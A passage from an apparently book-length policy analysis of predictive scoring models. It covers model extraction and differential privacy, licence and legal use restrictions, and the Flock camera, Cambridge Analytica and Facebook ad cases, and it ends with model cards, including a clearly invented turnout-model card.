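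These results hold for an attacker who has some data of the right kind, receives probabilities and knows what type of model to imitate. Other kinds of explanation leak more. A counterfactual explanation, which tells an applicant what change would have got them the loan, reveals a point close to the cut-off, and Magara and colleagues cite earlier work that built close copies of models from such points. A lender therefore has some reason to worry about giving one requester thousands of counterfactuals, but fear of copying is a poor reason to withhold the main grounds for a refusal from the person refused.

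### What differential privacy protects

Privacy methods address a different danger, that a release exposes someone whose record went into it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a type of model that stores some of its training examples, here pictures of handwritten digits, and then copied it through queries. The copy contained recognisable versions of the stored pictures. If the examples had been medical files, the queries would have exposed patients.

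Differential privacy is the best-known protection. A procedure has this property, at a level set by the number ε, if for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

P(result in S, using the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using the second dataset)

With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, including one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person took part or what their record contained.

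If 3,000 of the 10,000 registered voters in a neighbourhood voted last time, a statistician can publish the count with a privacy parameter of ε = 0.1 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. The published turnout will typically be off by about 0.14 percentage points. No one can tell from it whether a particular resident voted, and a campaign that skips neighbourhoods with turnout below 40% will skip this one with or without the noise.

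The same noise does hide very small groups. On a block with 50 voters, it amounts to 28 percentage points, which hides the block from both a campaign looking for people to drop and a civic group looking for people to register.

Differential privacy hides whether one person's record was used, but a model can still learn patterns that apply to people like them. It also does not protect people who were never in the data. Murmuration's turnout model scores everyone on the voter file, so even with perfect privacy for the people in its training sample, everyone else would still be scored.

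Differential privacy does not prevent people from copying a model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet anyone can recover the zeros by querying the model. They suggest protecting the weights instead, so that users could not tell from the answers which of two nearly identical models they were querying, but leave open how to do it.

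### What it would cost to rebuild the model

Restricting a model protects only to the extent that users would find it hard to get the same scores another way. To reproduce the scores, a user needs records that include the outcome, records on the people to be scored, and someone with the skill and computing power to fit a model.

Computing is cheap. Cantrell and colleagues used 959 hours of it for all 484 outcomes, about two hours each. Cleaning the survey data cost more because it took hundreds of researcher hours. Most of that work is programming, which AI coding agents now do quickly and for little money. Cantrell and colleagues also expect models such as TabPFN, which is already trained to make predictions from tables of data, to take over some of the cleaning and most of the search for the best method.

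A voter file is much tidier than their survey, so fitting a turnout model to one is probably a few hours' work for a coding agent and someone who can check the result. Coding agents also weaken a protection that seemed to exist for police scores. A department without an analyst might have gone without a model, but it already has the arrest records and now needs the analyst less.

That leaves the records as the expensive part, and their availability varies enormously.

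| | Turnout | Credit | National registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the outcomes | Election offices, which release them to campaigns in 46 states | Credit bureaus and lenders | A government statistics agency |
| Cost for an outsider to rebuild | Low | High | Prohibitive without the agency's permission |
| What a copy of the weights is good for | Scoring the whole voter file | Little, without people's credit files | Little, without people's register entries |
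| Where control does the most good | On contact lists, if anywhere | On the files | On the registers |

Model extraction is therefore less of a threat than it may seem. A campaign that copies a turnout model gets something it could have built itself. A high-cost lender that copies a credit formula still can't use it to find strangers with low scores, because it doesn't have their credit files. It would need to buy a list from a bureau, and that purchase is subject to the law on permissible purposes, which has the weaknesses that the ChoicePoint case exposed.

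Credit scoring models are easier to build than they used to be. Hundreds of firms now score people from mobile-money transfers or phone use, and a lender with a few years of its own loans can build a model to score anyone who provides similar records. The lender still can't score people who have never dealt with it.

### National registers and prediction challenges

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model that processes a person's life as a series of events, much as a language model processes a series of words. The researchers built it from records that Denmark links across its whole population. Statistics Denmark, the government agency that supplied the labour and health records, allows these records to be used only for scientific purposes. The paper lists seven laws that govern the data, including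 the EU's data protection regulation and the Danish criminal code.

An insurer or political party could not assemble the records needed to build its own life2vec at any realistic price, so restricting access protects people far better here than it does for turnout prediction. It does not protect them from the Danish state, which has everything it needs to build such a model. Danish law stops the state from scoring its residents this way, but parliament can amend that law.

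Researchers can learn how predictable people are even when the data are closed. In a prediction challenge, organisers give entrants some of the data, withhold some of the outcomes and score the predictions against those outcomes. Hundreds of researchers entered the Fragile Families Challenge, which used the same survey as Cantrell and colleagues and asked entrants to predict six outcomes. The best entries only modestly beat a regression on four variables that a subject expert had picked. The challenge taught the public something useful about the limits of prediction without giving landlords or police departments a tool. The winning scores may slightly overstate how well the winners did, because the organisers used the same held-out families to choose the winners and to report their scores.

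Secure data also doesn't always give the best predictions. Cantrell and colleagues describe a Dutch study of births and adoptions in which a small survey predicted better than population registers, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children. An outsider can run such a survey without anyone's permission. But the resulting model works only for people who have answered the questions, whereas a register covers everybody, including those who would have refused.

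### Openness and restriction

The strongest argument for openness is that outside evaluations exposed the failings of Chicago's first list and of Epic's sepsis tool. Chicago used the next four versions of its list for years without any such evaluation.

Access to data also affects who can replicate a model's results. Cantrell and colleagues have published their code and, for each outcome, the accuracy of the chosen model and the one-variable model, so anyone with access to the survey can rerun the work. Rerunning life2vec requires access to Danish registers.

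Openness also helps groups with little money. A national party can buy turnout scores or build them, while a tenants' association may have neither the budget nor the staff. If the scores are restricted, only the organisations that already had them benefit. Coding agents reduce this inequality, since the tenants' association can now build a turnout model too, but they also make restriction less effective, because groups that are refused access can do the same.

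The main argument for restricting access is that a developer can start with queries and publish the weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are published. Auditors can also check a model without the developer releasing it publicly, by testing it in a secure facility or through unlimited queries and comparing its predictions with what happened. But developers prefer friendly auditors, so a regulator or another independent body should choose them.

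Restricting access to a model can still help when the model is easy to rebuild, because many misuses are casual. Chicago police officers saw risk scores because the department printed them in arrest reports, and very few of those officers would have built a list of their own. A restriction may stop a curious employee even if a determined campaign could get around it in an afternoon.

Keeping a turnout model secret would probably hamper auditors and small groups more than hostile campaigns, so it is better to publish the model along with its accuracy for each group. For credit and national registers, where the records are closed, it makes more sense to keep the files and score lists closed and give independent auditors access. The choice is harder for police models because the likeliest misuser already holds the data, so withholding a model mainly keeps it from outsiders who could test it.

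### Access that widens unnoticed

A city or developer can end up giving wider access than it chose to. Mountain View, California, installed its first automated licence-plate camera in August 2024, under a contract with Flock Safety. Plate records are not scores, but police can easily turn them into scores, as the Border Patrol's system for flagging drivers shows. City policy required the police chief or someone he named to approve every outside agency before it could search the records. State law also forbids sharing them with agencies outside California.

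Both rules were broken. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock had turned on a "nationwide" search setting for the one camera then running. Several federal agencies used it between August and November 2024, including two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an air force base in Virginia. A separate "statewide" setting opened 29 of the city's eventual 30 cameras to California agencies that the police had never approved. The police switched off the statewide setting on 5 January 2026, nearly 17 months after the first camera went live.

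San José Spotlight (2026) reported that more than 250 unapproved agencies ran roughly 600,000 searches of the city's records between December 2024 and December 2025. The figure does not show how many plates those searches found. Redwood City discovered the same statewide tool running on its own system, and police there told The Almanac that agencies searching the database did not necessarily receive any of the city's images. No one can say what agencies received from the federal searches of 2024, because Flock had not kept the records.

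Accounts differ on how the national setting came to be on. The city blames Flock. According to the police chief's report, quoted in the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026), the company had never presented the lookup tools to the department as something it could configure. KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* reported that nobody was quite sure how it happened. Accounts also differ on how the problem was discovered. The city credits an audit by its own police, while Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) credits the newspaper's public records request.

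The chief shut off all the cameras on 2 February, and on 24 February the council voted unanimously to end the contract (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). The city could stop future searches but had no way to recall the results of earlier ones.

Berkeley found a similar problem in July 2025, when a police audit showed that outside agencies had searched the city's plate records through the statewide tool using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the two main federal immigration enforcement agencies. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a set of letters from Berkeley's civilian police oversight body, traces the problem partly to the city's contract with Flock, which lets the company upgrade its platform without the city's consent whenever it considers the upgrade necessary to stay competitive. The board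 wanted the city to insist on written consent before Flock changed any feature that affects who can search.

Another clause gives Flock a permanent licence to use anonymised versions of the city's data, even after the contract ends. The board warned that plate scans with times and places attached are easy to trace back to individuals. CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) reported in September that the state's legislature had failed for the fifth year running to pass tighter rules on collecting and sharing plate data.

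Mountain View had a sound policy but relied on a vendor's settings to enforce it. The city would have found the gap between the two in the first week if it had asked an unapproved police department to try a search. Developers who sell scores through someone else's platform can run the same test with an account that should have no access, and repeat it after every software update.

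## Writing use restrictions that bind later users

Access controls stop helping once someone has the model or its scores. After that, developers and regulators depend on use restrictions, the terms in a licence, contract, platform rule or law that forbid certain uses by people who already have access. These terms are cheap to write, and many have no effect. A restriction binds later users only when four conditions hold:

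- Whoever enforces it knows who the users are.
- Someone can see a breach.
- A breach costs the user more than it earns.
- The restriction still applies to the next person who receives the model or scores.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter breaches even though some go undetected. If a breach earns G, the penalty is F and a share d of breaches are detected, breaking the rule is profitable whenever G is greater than d × F. Suppose a company sells a list of 10,000 people who score 540 on the credit scale used earlier, on condition that nobody on it is offered the expensive loan. A high-cost lender offers it to them anyway, and 2% accept. The lender expects to earn $347 on each of the 200 loans, or $69,400 in all. If one breach in ten is detected, the penalty has to exceed $694,000, or about $69 a name.

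The seller can't easily write that penalty into the contract. US courts usually refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above the seller's own loss, and a seller loses almost nothing when a buyer overcharges strangers. A legislature can set a much higher penalty. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can claim between $100 and $1,000 each for a wilful violation.

| Type of restriction | Users known? | Breach visible? | Breach costly? | Reaches the next user? |
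|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on a downloadable model | No | Rarely | Not so far | On paper |
| Terms for buyers or account holders | Yes, at first | Mostly on the provider's own systems | Loss of the account, sometimes damages | Only if the buyer passes them on |
| Rule built into a platform | Yes | Yes, to the platform | If a court or regulator checks | The data stay on the platform |
| Law on use | Not always | Through complaints, audits and leaks | If its penalties apply to the user | Yes, within the jurisdiction |

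### Licences that list forbidden uses

Software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow any use of the code as long as people keep the copyright notice and licence text. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed AI licences that forbid particular uses, as a legally enforceable complement to legislation. The best-known of these are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL.

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a licence that any developer can attach to a model. It lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, but lists 13 forbidden uses. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement. Modified versions include a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs, so on paper the licence also covers copies made by querying the model.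 The licensor reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but has little practical ability to do so when the file is on someone else's computer.

The wording fits police scores best. It forbids generating information for law enforcement, such as a prediction that someone will commit a crime. In Chicago, it would probably have allowed a list of likely shooting victims for outreach workers but not the same list for police commanders. It would also have forbidden the police department's own service programme.

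The wording does not suit credit and turnout scores well. One clause forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, so a lender could avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Another forbids any use that has the effect of harming people because of their social behaviour or predicted characteristics. Read literally, this covers a bank that refuses a loan over a low score, and perhaps a campaign that skips people who rarely vote, though no clause mentions elections. If almost every user violates a clause, users cannot tell from it which uses the developer would object to.

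A use restriction is better if it forbids actions that an outsider can check without knowing anyone's motive. A licence for a turnout model could forbid using the scores to choose who receives a message urging people not to vote, and anyone who received the message could show it to the developer. If a campaign doesn't contact people with low scores, there is no such evidence, so the licence would have to require an action instead. For example, it could require campaigns to contact a random 5% of people below their score cut-off and record whom they chose.

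RAIL licences spread quickly at first, from 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024 (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*). Developers interviewed for the paper wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that 12.1% of licensed models had use restrictions by May 2025, compared with 61.5% under ordinary open-source licences. Only about 650,000 of the 1.7 million models had any licence, so roughly 79,000 were restricted. The number of restricted models had nearly doubled since January 2024 while their share had halved, though the two counts may have classified licences differently. McDuff and colleagues describe tools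 for tracking whether anyone obeys the terms as "severely lacking".

### How the terms get lost

Developers often take a published model, train it further and publish the result under a new name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared licences across 320,065 pairs of original and derived models. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from commercial and restrictive licences to more permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes them on to include its terms, which forbid certain uses. When developers changed it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. The 15% includes changes that the original licence allowed, so it isn't a rate of violations. Someone who republishes a modified Gemma model under an MIT licence alone, however, has dropped terms they agreed to pass on.

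The loss looks far greater when models are built into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced 362,424 links between models and the programs that use them, and judged that 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. Where the model had a machine-learning licence, a category that includes those with use restrictions, only 0.4% of programs kept a licence of that kind.

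These figures depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under two older sets of rules, only 3.2% and 1.1% of the same links were in conflict. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older rules ignore terms specific to AI licences, and this plausibly explains most of the gap. However, they found the programs by searching code for model names and then checking that the code loaded the model. Such a program often downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs, so its author may never have distributed a copy. An MIT licence on the program would then cover only the author's own code, and the model's restrictions would still apply to whoever runs it. That person will probably never see them, so the 0.4% is better evidence that users don't know about the restrictions than that developers violate them.

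Developers often drop even simple licence terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked only at models and programs with permissive licences. When a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the programs using it kept the notice. Use restrictions can be harder to follow, because keeping a notice takes a few lines of text while obeying a restriction can mean giving up a customer.

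### Whether a court would enforce them

Some developers have suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction when Henderson and Lemley (2025) reviewed enforcement in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They think this is because the developers' legal position is weak. An ordinary open-source licence works because the author owns the copyright and can withdraw permission to copy from anyone who breaks the terms. Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because they are numbers produced by a training algorithm. If it doesn't, the developer can't enforce the terms by withdrawing permission to copy.

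A developer can still use contract law, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. If one campaign accepts a restrictive licence, downloads a turnout model and reposts it on another site without the licence, the next campaign to download it has not agreed to any terms. If the developer can identify the first campaign, it could sue that campaign.

US copyright law can also override a contract that only recreates control over copying. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to survive this challenge more often than bans on building competing models, because harmful-use bans concern what the user does to other people. They would still prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid, partly because private terms can stop competitors and researchers.

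A written contract with a known buyer is more likely to restrict use than a licence on a public download. A company that sells score lists to 50 campaigns can name the forbidden actions, ban resale and refuse to supply next year's scores to anyone who breaks the terms. The threat of losing future scores works on buyers who expect to return, but not on one who needs a list for only one election.

### The transfer to Cambridge Analytica

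In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a Facebook app for his own studies. He agreed to Facebook's rules for developers, which forbade selling users' data or passing it to anyone who meant to profit from it. In June 2014 his company agreed to collect data for an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, score the people in it and match them to US voter records.

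The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint against the firm, describes the method. A survey company paid about 270,000 Americans to answer questions and let the app collect their Facebook data and their friends' data. An algorithm learned which "liked" pages were associated with which answers, and Kogan used it to score the friends, who had not answered the questions. The scores covered personality, political views and how often people voted. About half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the partners added a false promise that the app would not collect names or other identifying information. They obtained data on at least 30 million identifiable Americans.

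Facebook knew who Kogan was but little about what he was doing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook generally did not vet developers, requiring only that they tick a box accepting its rules, and that enforcement depended partly on how much money a violator brought in.

Facebook learned of the sale in December 2015 from a report in *The Guardian*. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, described what followed in a complaint. Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the scores. Six months later Kogan admitted that he had also sold the data behind them. Cambridge Analytica certified in April 2017 that it had deleted everything. More than 30 Facebook employees knew of the breach, but the company did not disclose it until March 2018. Facebook (2018) also said then that it had heard some of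 the data still existed. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that some people or companies still held the data or models built from it.

Facebook removed Kogan's app only after he had delivered the data and been paid. Its rules bound him as a developer but gave it little power over the firm that paid him. Regulators imposed two large penalties on Facebook, neither of them for using the scores on voters. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order, and $100 million to the SEC for misleading investors.

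An access control would have prevented most of this. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year. Kogan collected the data during that year.

### Housing ads on Facebook

A platform can also build a restriction into its own software, so it doesn't have to rely on users' promises. Facebook used to let advertisers use age, sex and postcode to choose who saw ads for housing, jobs and credit. After civil rights groups sued, it agreed in March 2019 to remove those options for such ads.

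Facebook's own system, as well as advertisers, skewed who saw an ad. It favours people it predicts are likely to respond, so a prediction about group behaviour affects every delivery. In an experiment published in 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with the same targeting and budgets, without asking for a skewed audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies one that was 75% Black.

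Facebook also rewrote a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, so that it no longer used age, sex or postcode. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave both versions deliberately skewed customer lists, and the new version's audiences were often almost as skewed as the old version's. Other data about people served as proxies for the removed information, as supermarket purchases did for customers' sex.

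In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to drop the tool for finding similar people in housing ads and to build a system that would reduce skew, under court oversight. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. The court order mattered far more than the penalty, which equalled about half a minute of Meta's revenue that year, about $117 billion.

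Once enough people have seen a housing ad, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares them, by sex and estimated race, with everyone the advertiser's settings allowed to see it. If the two groups differ, the system changes the ad's bids for the next viewers. It estimates race from surnames and addresses, and adds random noise to protect individuals.

The gap is roughly the share of views that would have to go to other people for an ad's actual audience to match its eligible audience. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but get 58% of the views, the gap is 8%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap at or below 10% for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked Meta's figures.

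Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real ads and reported in 2025 that it reduced skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticise the settlement's terms for counting views instead of people. Meta could meet its targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few members of an under-served group, or by showing the ad to fewer people overall.

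The rule comes closer to meeting all four conditions than any licence does. Meta knows its advertisers and measures each ad, the ads stay on its platform, and a judge could punish a breach. But court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the settlement doesn't oblige Meta to keep the system running after that. A similar case would also need a regulator willing to sue over unintended skew, and federal agencies have been abandoning that legal theory in lending.

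### The EU ban on predicting crime

Law is the only one of these tools that can bind people who never agreed to it. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits. The ban applies no matter how many times the model has been passed on.

It has several exceptions and gaps:

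- Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to the crime.
- The ban covers predictions about people, so it generally leaves out forecasts of where crime will happen.
- It does not cover predictions of who will be a victim.
- The Act's preamble also leaves out tools that look for fraud in suspicious transactions, and tools that help customs officers locate drugs from known trafficking routes.

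The most important word in the restriction is "solely". Each score on Chicago's first list looks like profiling, because it rested on what had happened to the person's associates. A police force could add an officer's opinion or a witness report to the same score and argue that the prediction no longer rested solely on profiling. If that argument succeeded, the Act would treat the system as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Until then, the force would mainly have to follow data protection law.

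The gap for victims has a good side, since it lets cities use models like the one Heller and colleagues built to decide whom to offer services. But the Act doesn't require cities to offer services, so police could still use a victim list to look for suspects, as Chicago police apparently did.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so the penalty is more certain for firms that sell such systems than for police forces that use them. The ban may still work where police buy software, but much less well where they build it themselves.

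### City bans

Santa Cruz, California, one of the first US cities to try predictive policing, banned it by a unanimous council vote in June 2020. The ordinance, which the digital rights group EFF quotes, covers software that predicts crime trends, where crime will happen, who will commit it, or who will be affected. It has no exception for using predictions to help people, so it would apparently also stop the police from using a model that predicts victims to choose people for a job programme.

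Santa Cruz can reverse its ban on predictive policing only through new public legislation and a finding that the technology cannot perpetuate bias. In the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union called this "ironclad". PredPol, which had supplied the city, supported the ordinance and said its software already met the condition, a reading that can't be squared with the lawyer's. A condition like this needs to specify the test and who carries it out, because otherwise a vendor can claim to meet it by pointing out that its formula doesn't use race.

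The ban is easy to enforce because the user is the city's own police department, and the council can see what software it buys. But the department had already stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became police chief, so comparing patrols before and after the vote would show little about the ban's effect. Mills thought the forecasts could have worked if officers had used them to solve problems with residents, but he said the department had used them "to do purely enforcement".

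Oakland and New Orleans passed similar bans within about a year. New Orleans loosened its ordinance's limits on facial recognition in 2022, so a later council can undo this kind of rule fairly quickly. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took over parts of the business. The Baltimore simulations suggest that a ban on software may also leave the feedback loop in place.

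### Political ads in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Online, advertisers may target political ads using only personal data that people provided themselves, and only if those people gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, and requires labels that show who paid for an ad and whether it was targeted. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

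These rules would have made the "Deterrence" audience of 2016 illegal, at least for online ads. They would also stop most online reminders targeted with turnout scores, because few people have agreed to be scored for that purpose. The rules cover paid messages designed to influence voting behaviour, which can include a campaign's reminder to its own supporters. Official notices about how and when to vote are exempt.

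Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would stop carrying both political and social issue ads there, calling the requirements unworkable. Both companies had the staff to comply, but political ads bring in a small part of their revenue, and a fine would depend on their total turnover.

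Their exit removed a channel for discouraging voters, but also a cheap way for small parties and civic groups to reach people. It probably hurts newcomers most, since established parties already have members, mailing lists and press coverage. It also makes campaigns harder for outsiders to examine. Paid ads used to appear in a public library with their sponsors' names, while posts by paid influencers or organised supporters are much harder to trace. The regulation covers paid influencers, but someone has to notice the payment before the rules can be enforced. Parties can also still use scores to choose which doors to knock on, subject to general data protection law.

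### Bans on credit checks by employers

A ban can also hurt people it was meant to help. Starting with Washington State in 2007, about ten US states restricted employers' use of credit reports in hiring. Legislators worried that the reports shut out people who had fallen into debt because they had lost a job, and that this hurt Black applicants most. Most of the laws exempt some jobs, such as those in banks.

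The economists Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson compared states before and after the bans and estimated that the bans reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by roughly 7% to 16%. Black workers hired after a ban were also somewhat more likely to lose or leave their new jobs.

Their explanation is that employers lost a useful signal and fell back on worse ones. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 70% chance of doing well. Of 100 applicants from one group, 60 would do well, but the employer can't tell which ones from interviews. Of those 60, 50 have clean credit reports, as do 15 of the other 40. With credit checks, the employer hires the 65 people with clean reports, because 50 of them, or 77%, would do well. Without credit checks, each of the 100 has a 60% chance of doing well, and the employer hires nobody. The ban does less damage to a group whose interviews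 are more informative. A biased interviewer may well learn less about Black applicants, so they would lose more from the ban.

A 2016 working paper by Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag estimated that bans on employer credit checks raised employment by 2.3% to 3.3% in neighbourhoods with low credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers ended up relatively worse off. Leora Friedberg and colleagues found that jobseekers in financial trouble got work faster after a ban.

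These results can all be true, because a ban helps people with bad credit and hurts people whose good credit was their best evidence against an employer's low expectations. Many Black jobseekers are in each group, so the overall effect on them depends on which group is larger and on what employers use instead of credit checks. The 7% to 16% estimate still looks large, because many employers checked credit for only some jobs. The bans also came while the labour market was recovering from the 2008 financial crisis, which makes states harder to compare.

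For a similar reason, Ross and Spencer oppose a ban on sharing vote histories. Before banning a score, legislators should find out what its users would use instead and test whether the replacement treats people any better.

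## Documenting a model for buyers, regulators and the people scored

A licence or a law can forbid some uses of a model, but buyers still need to know what it predicts, how well it works for each group and which uses its developer ruled out. Developers and public bodies provide this information in four main kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | When | Who should act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
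| Datasheet | The people who assembled the data | Before anyone trains a model on it | Developers choosing training data |
| Model card | The developer | At release, and again for each new version | Buyers and other downstream users |
| Impact assessment | The organisation that plans to use the model | Before first use | Its managers, and any regulator that asks for it |
| Public algorithm register | Public bodies, one entry per tool | Usually once a tool is in use | Journalists, campaign groups, legislators and people affected |

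Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the people who assembled a dataset explain why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected it and which uses it doesn't suit. Anyone writing one for Chicago's arrest records would have had to note that the records left out shooting victims whom the police had never arrested. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues then proposed model cards, short standard documents that cover what a model predicts, how well, for whom, and which uses are out of scope.

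An organisation writes an impact assessment about its own plans. EU data protection law requires one before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the organisation must consult the regulator if it can't reduce the risk. Canadian federal agencies answer a questionnaire before they automate a decision, and the result determines which safeguards they need, such as outside review. An assessment can stop a project before the model scores anyone, but the organisation writing it usually wants the project to go ahead. After London's Metropolitan Police assessed its pilot of software from the US data company Palantir, Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) identified gaps around surveillance, transparency and staff consultation.

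The best-known public register is the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021. The standard's template has two tiers, one of them a short summary for general readers, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency. Hampshire Constabulary and Thames Valley Police filled it in for a tool that assesses risk in domestic abuse cases. Their entry, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, lists the name of the detective responsible, the supplier and an address for questions.

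### A card for an invented turnout model

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Riverton City Turnout Score, version 2 |
| Predicted outcome | Whether a registered voter casts a ballot in the city election of 2 November 2027 |
| Base rate | 24% of registered voters voted in the city election of November 2025 |
| Calibration by group | Tested on 20,000 voters in the 2025 election. Aged 18–29: 8% predicted, 12% voted. Aged 30–64: 22% predicted, 22% voted. Aged 65 and over: 41% predicted, 38% voted. All ages: 24% predicted, 24% voted |
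| Intended action rule | Post one reminder to everyone scoring 0.15 to 0.50. Also post one to a random 5% of people below 0.15, and keep the list |
| Opposite use, and who could carry it out | Discourage people scoring 0.15 to 0.50, or drop everyone below 0.15 from all contact. Any campaign, party or advocacy group that holds the voter file and these scores could do either |
| Forbidden uses | Choosing who receives false voting information or a message urging people not to vote. Decisions about voter registration, credit, jobs or policing. Passing on the scores without this card |
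| Expiry date | 3 November 2027. Delete all copies by then |
| Contact for recall | The release officer, at the phone number printed in every score file. Each holder must register a contact of its own |

A buyer who knows the outcome a model predicts and its base rate can work out what a score means. Someone who scores 0.30 is more likely to vote than the average resident of Riverton. A campaign that reused the scores in a presidential year would badly underestimate turnout.

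The overall calibration looks perfect only because the errors for young and old voters cancel out. Predictions for people under 30 are a third too low. If that holds at every score, a young person with a true 15% chance of voting scores 0.10, and the action rule drops them. A buyer can fix this by lowering the cut-off to 0.10 for that age group, and a youth organisation can ask campaigns whether they have done so.

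An auditor who obtains a campaign's mailing list can check it against the action rule. Comparing the turnout of the random 5% with that of everyone else who scores below 0.15 also shows whether reminders work on people whom campaigns usually ignore. If 100,000 people score below 0.15 and 7% of them vote, the difference between the two groups will vary by about 0.4 percentage points through chance alone. An ordinary postcard raises turnout by less than that, so several cities would have to pool their results to detect the effect.

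The card forbids discouraging messages but does not forbid skipping people, because a ban on skipping would be hard to check. The opposite-use field is therefore mainly for people who can watch the likely misusers, such as election officials and reporters. It also prevents a buyer from claiming later that nobody foresaw the harm.

If every file carries an expiry date, anyone who finds an old score can see that it has lapsed, which would have helped with Chicago's outdated police scores. A worried employee can call the recall contact, and the developer can use the register of holders to reach everyone who received the file directly.

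Few of the people scored will read such a card. Participants in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, public research by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, thought that when a lot is at stake, people should get the information before or when they deal with the algorithm. US lenders send refusal notices only after the decision. A campaign could print a line about the score on its reminders, but the people it skipped would not receive those reminders, so a group that represents them has to read the card instead.

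### How complete model cards are

Most evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, where developers can publish a model without writing one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67% of the site's models. The median card was about 238 words, slightly longer than the Riverton card, so length is not the main obstacle to including the fields above.

Developers mostly write model cards for people who want to run the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation measures. About 60% listed out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% dealt with how to interpret the model's output.

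Documentation is less complete in larger surveys. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored 97,940 records by how fully they could fill in a standard inventory of a model's components. The average score was 54 out of 100, but the part that comes from model cards averaged 19.5%, the lowest of five categories. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which training data was disclosed for 14% and any information about bias was reported for 18%.

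These studies measure whether developers filled in a field, not whether the entry is true. Hugging Face also hosts many experiments and copies that nobody relies on, and few of its models predict voting, crime or repayment. The figures are good evidence of what developers do when nobody requires a card, but weak evidence about commercial score sellers.

### The UK register and the police

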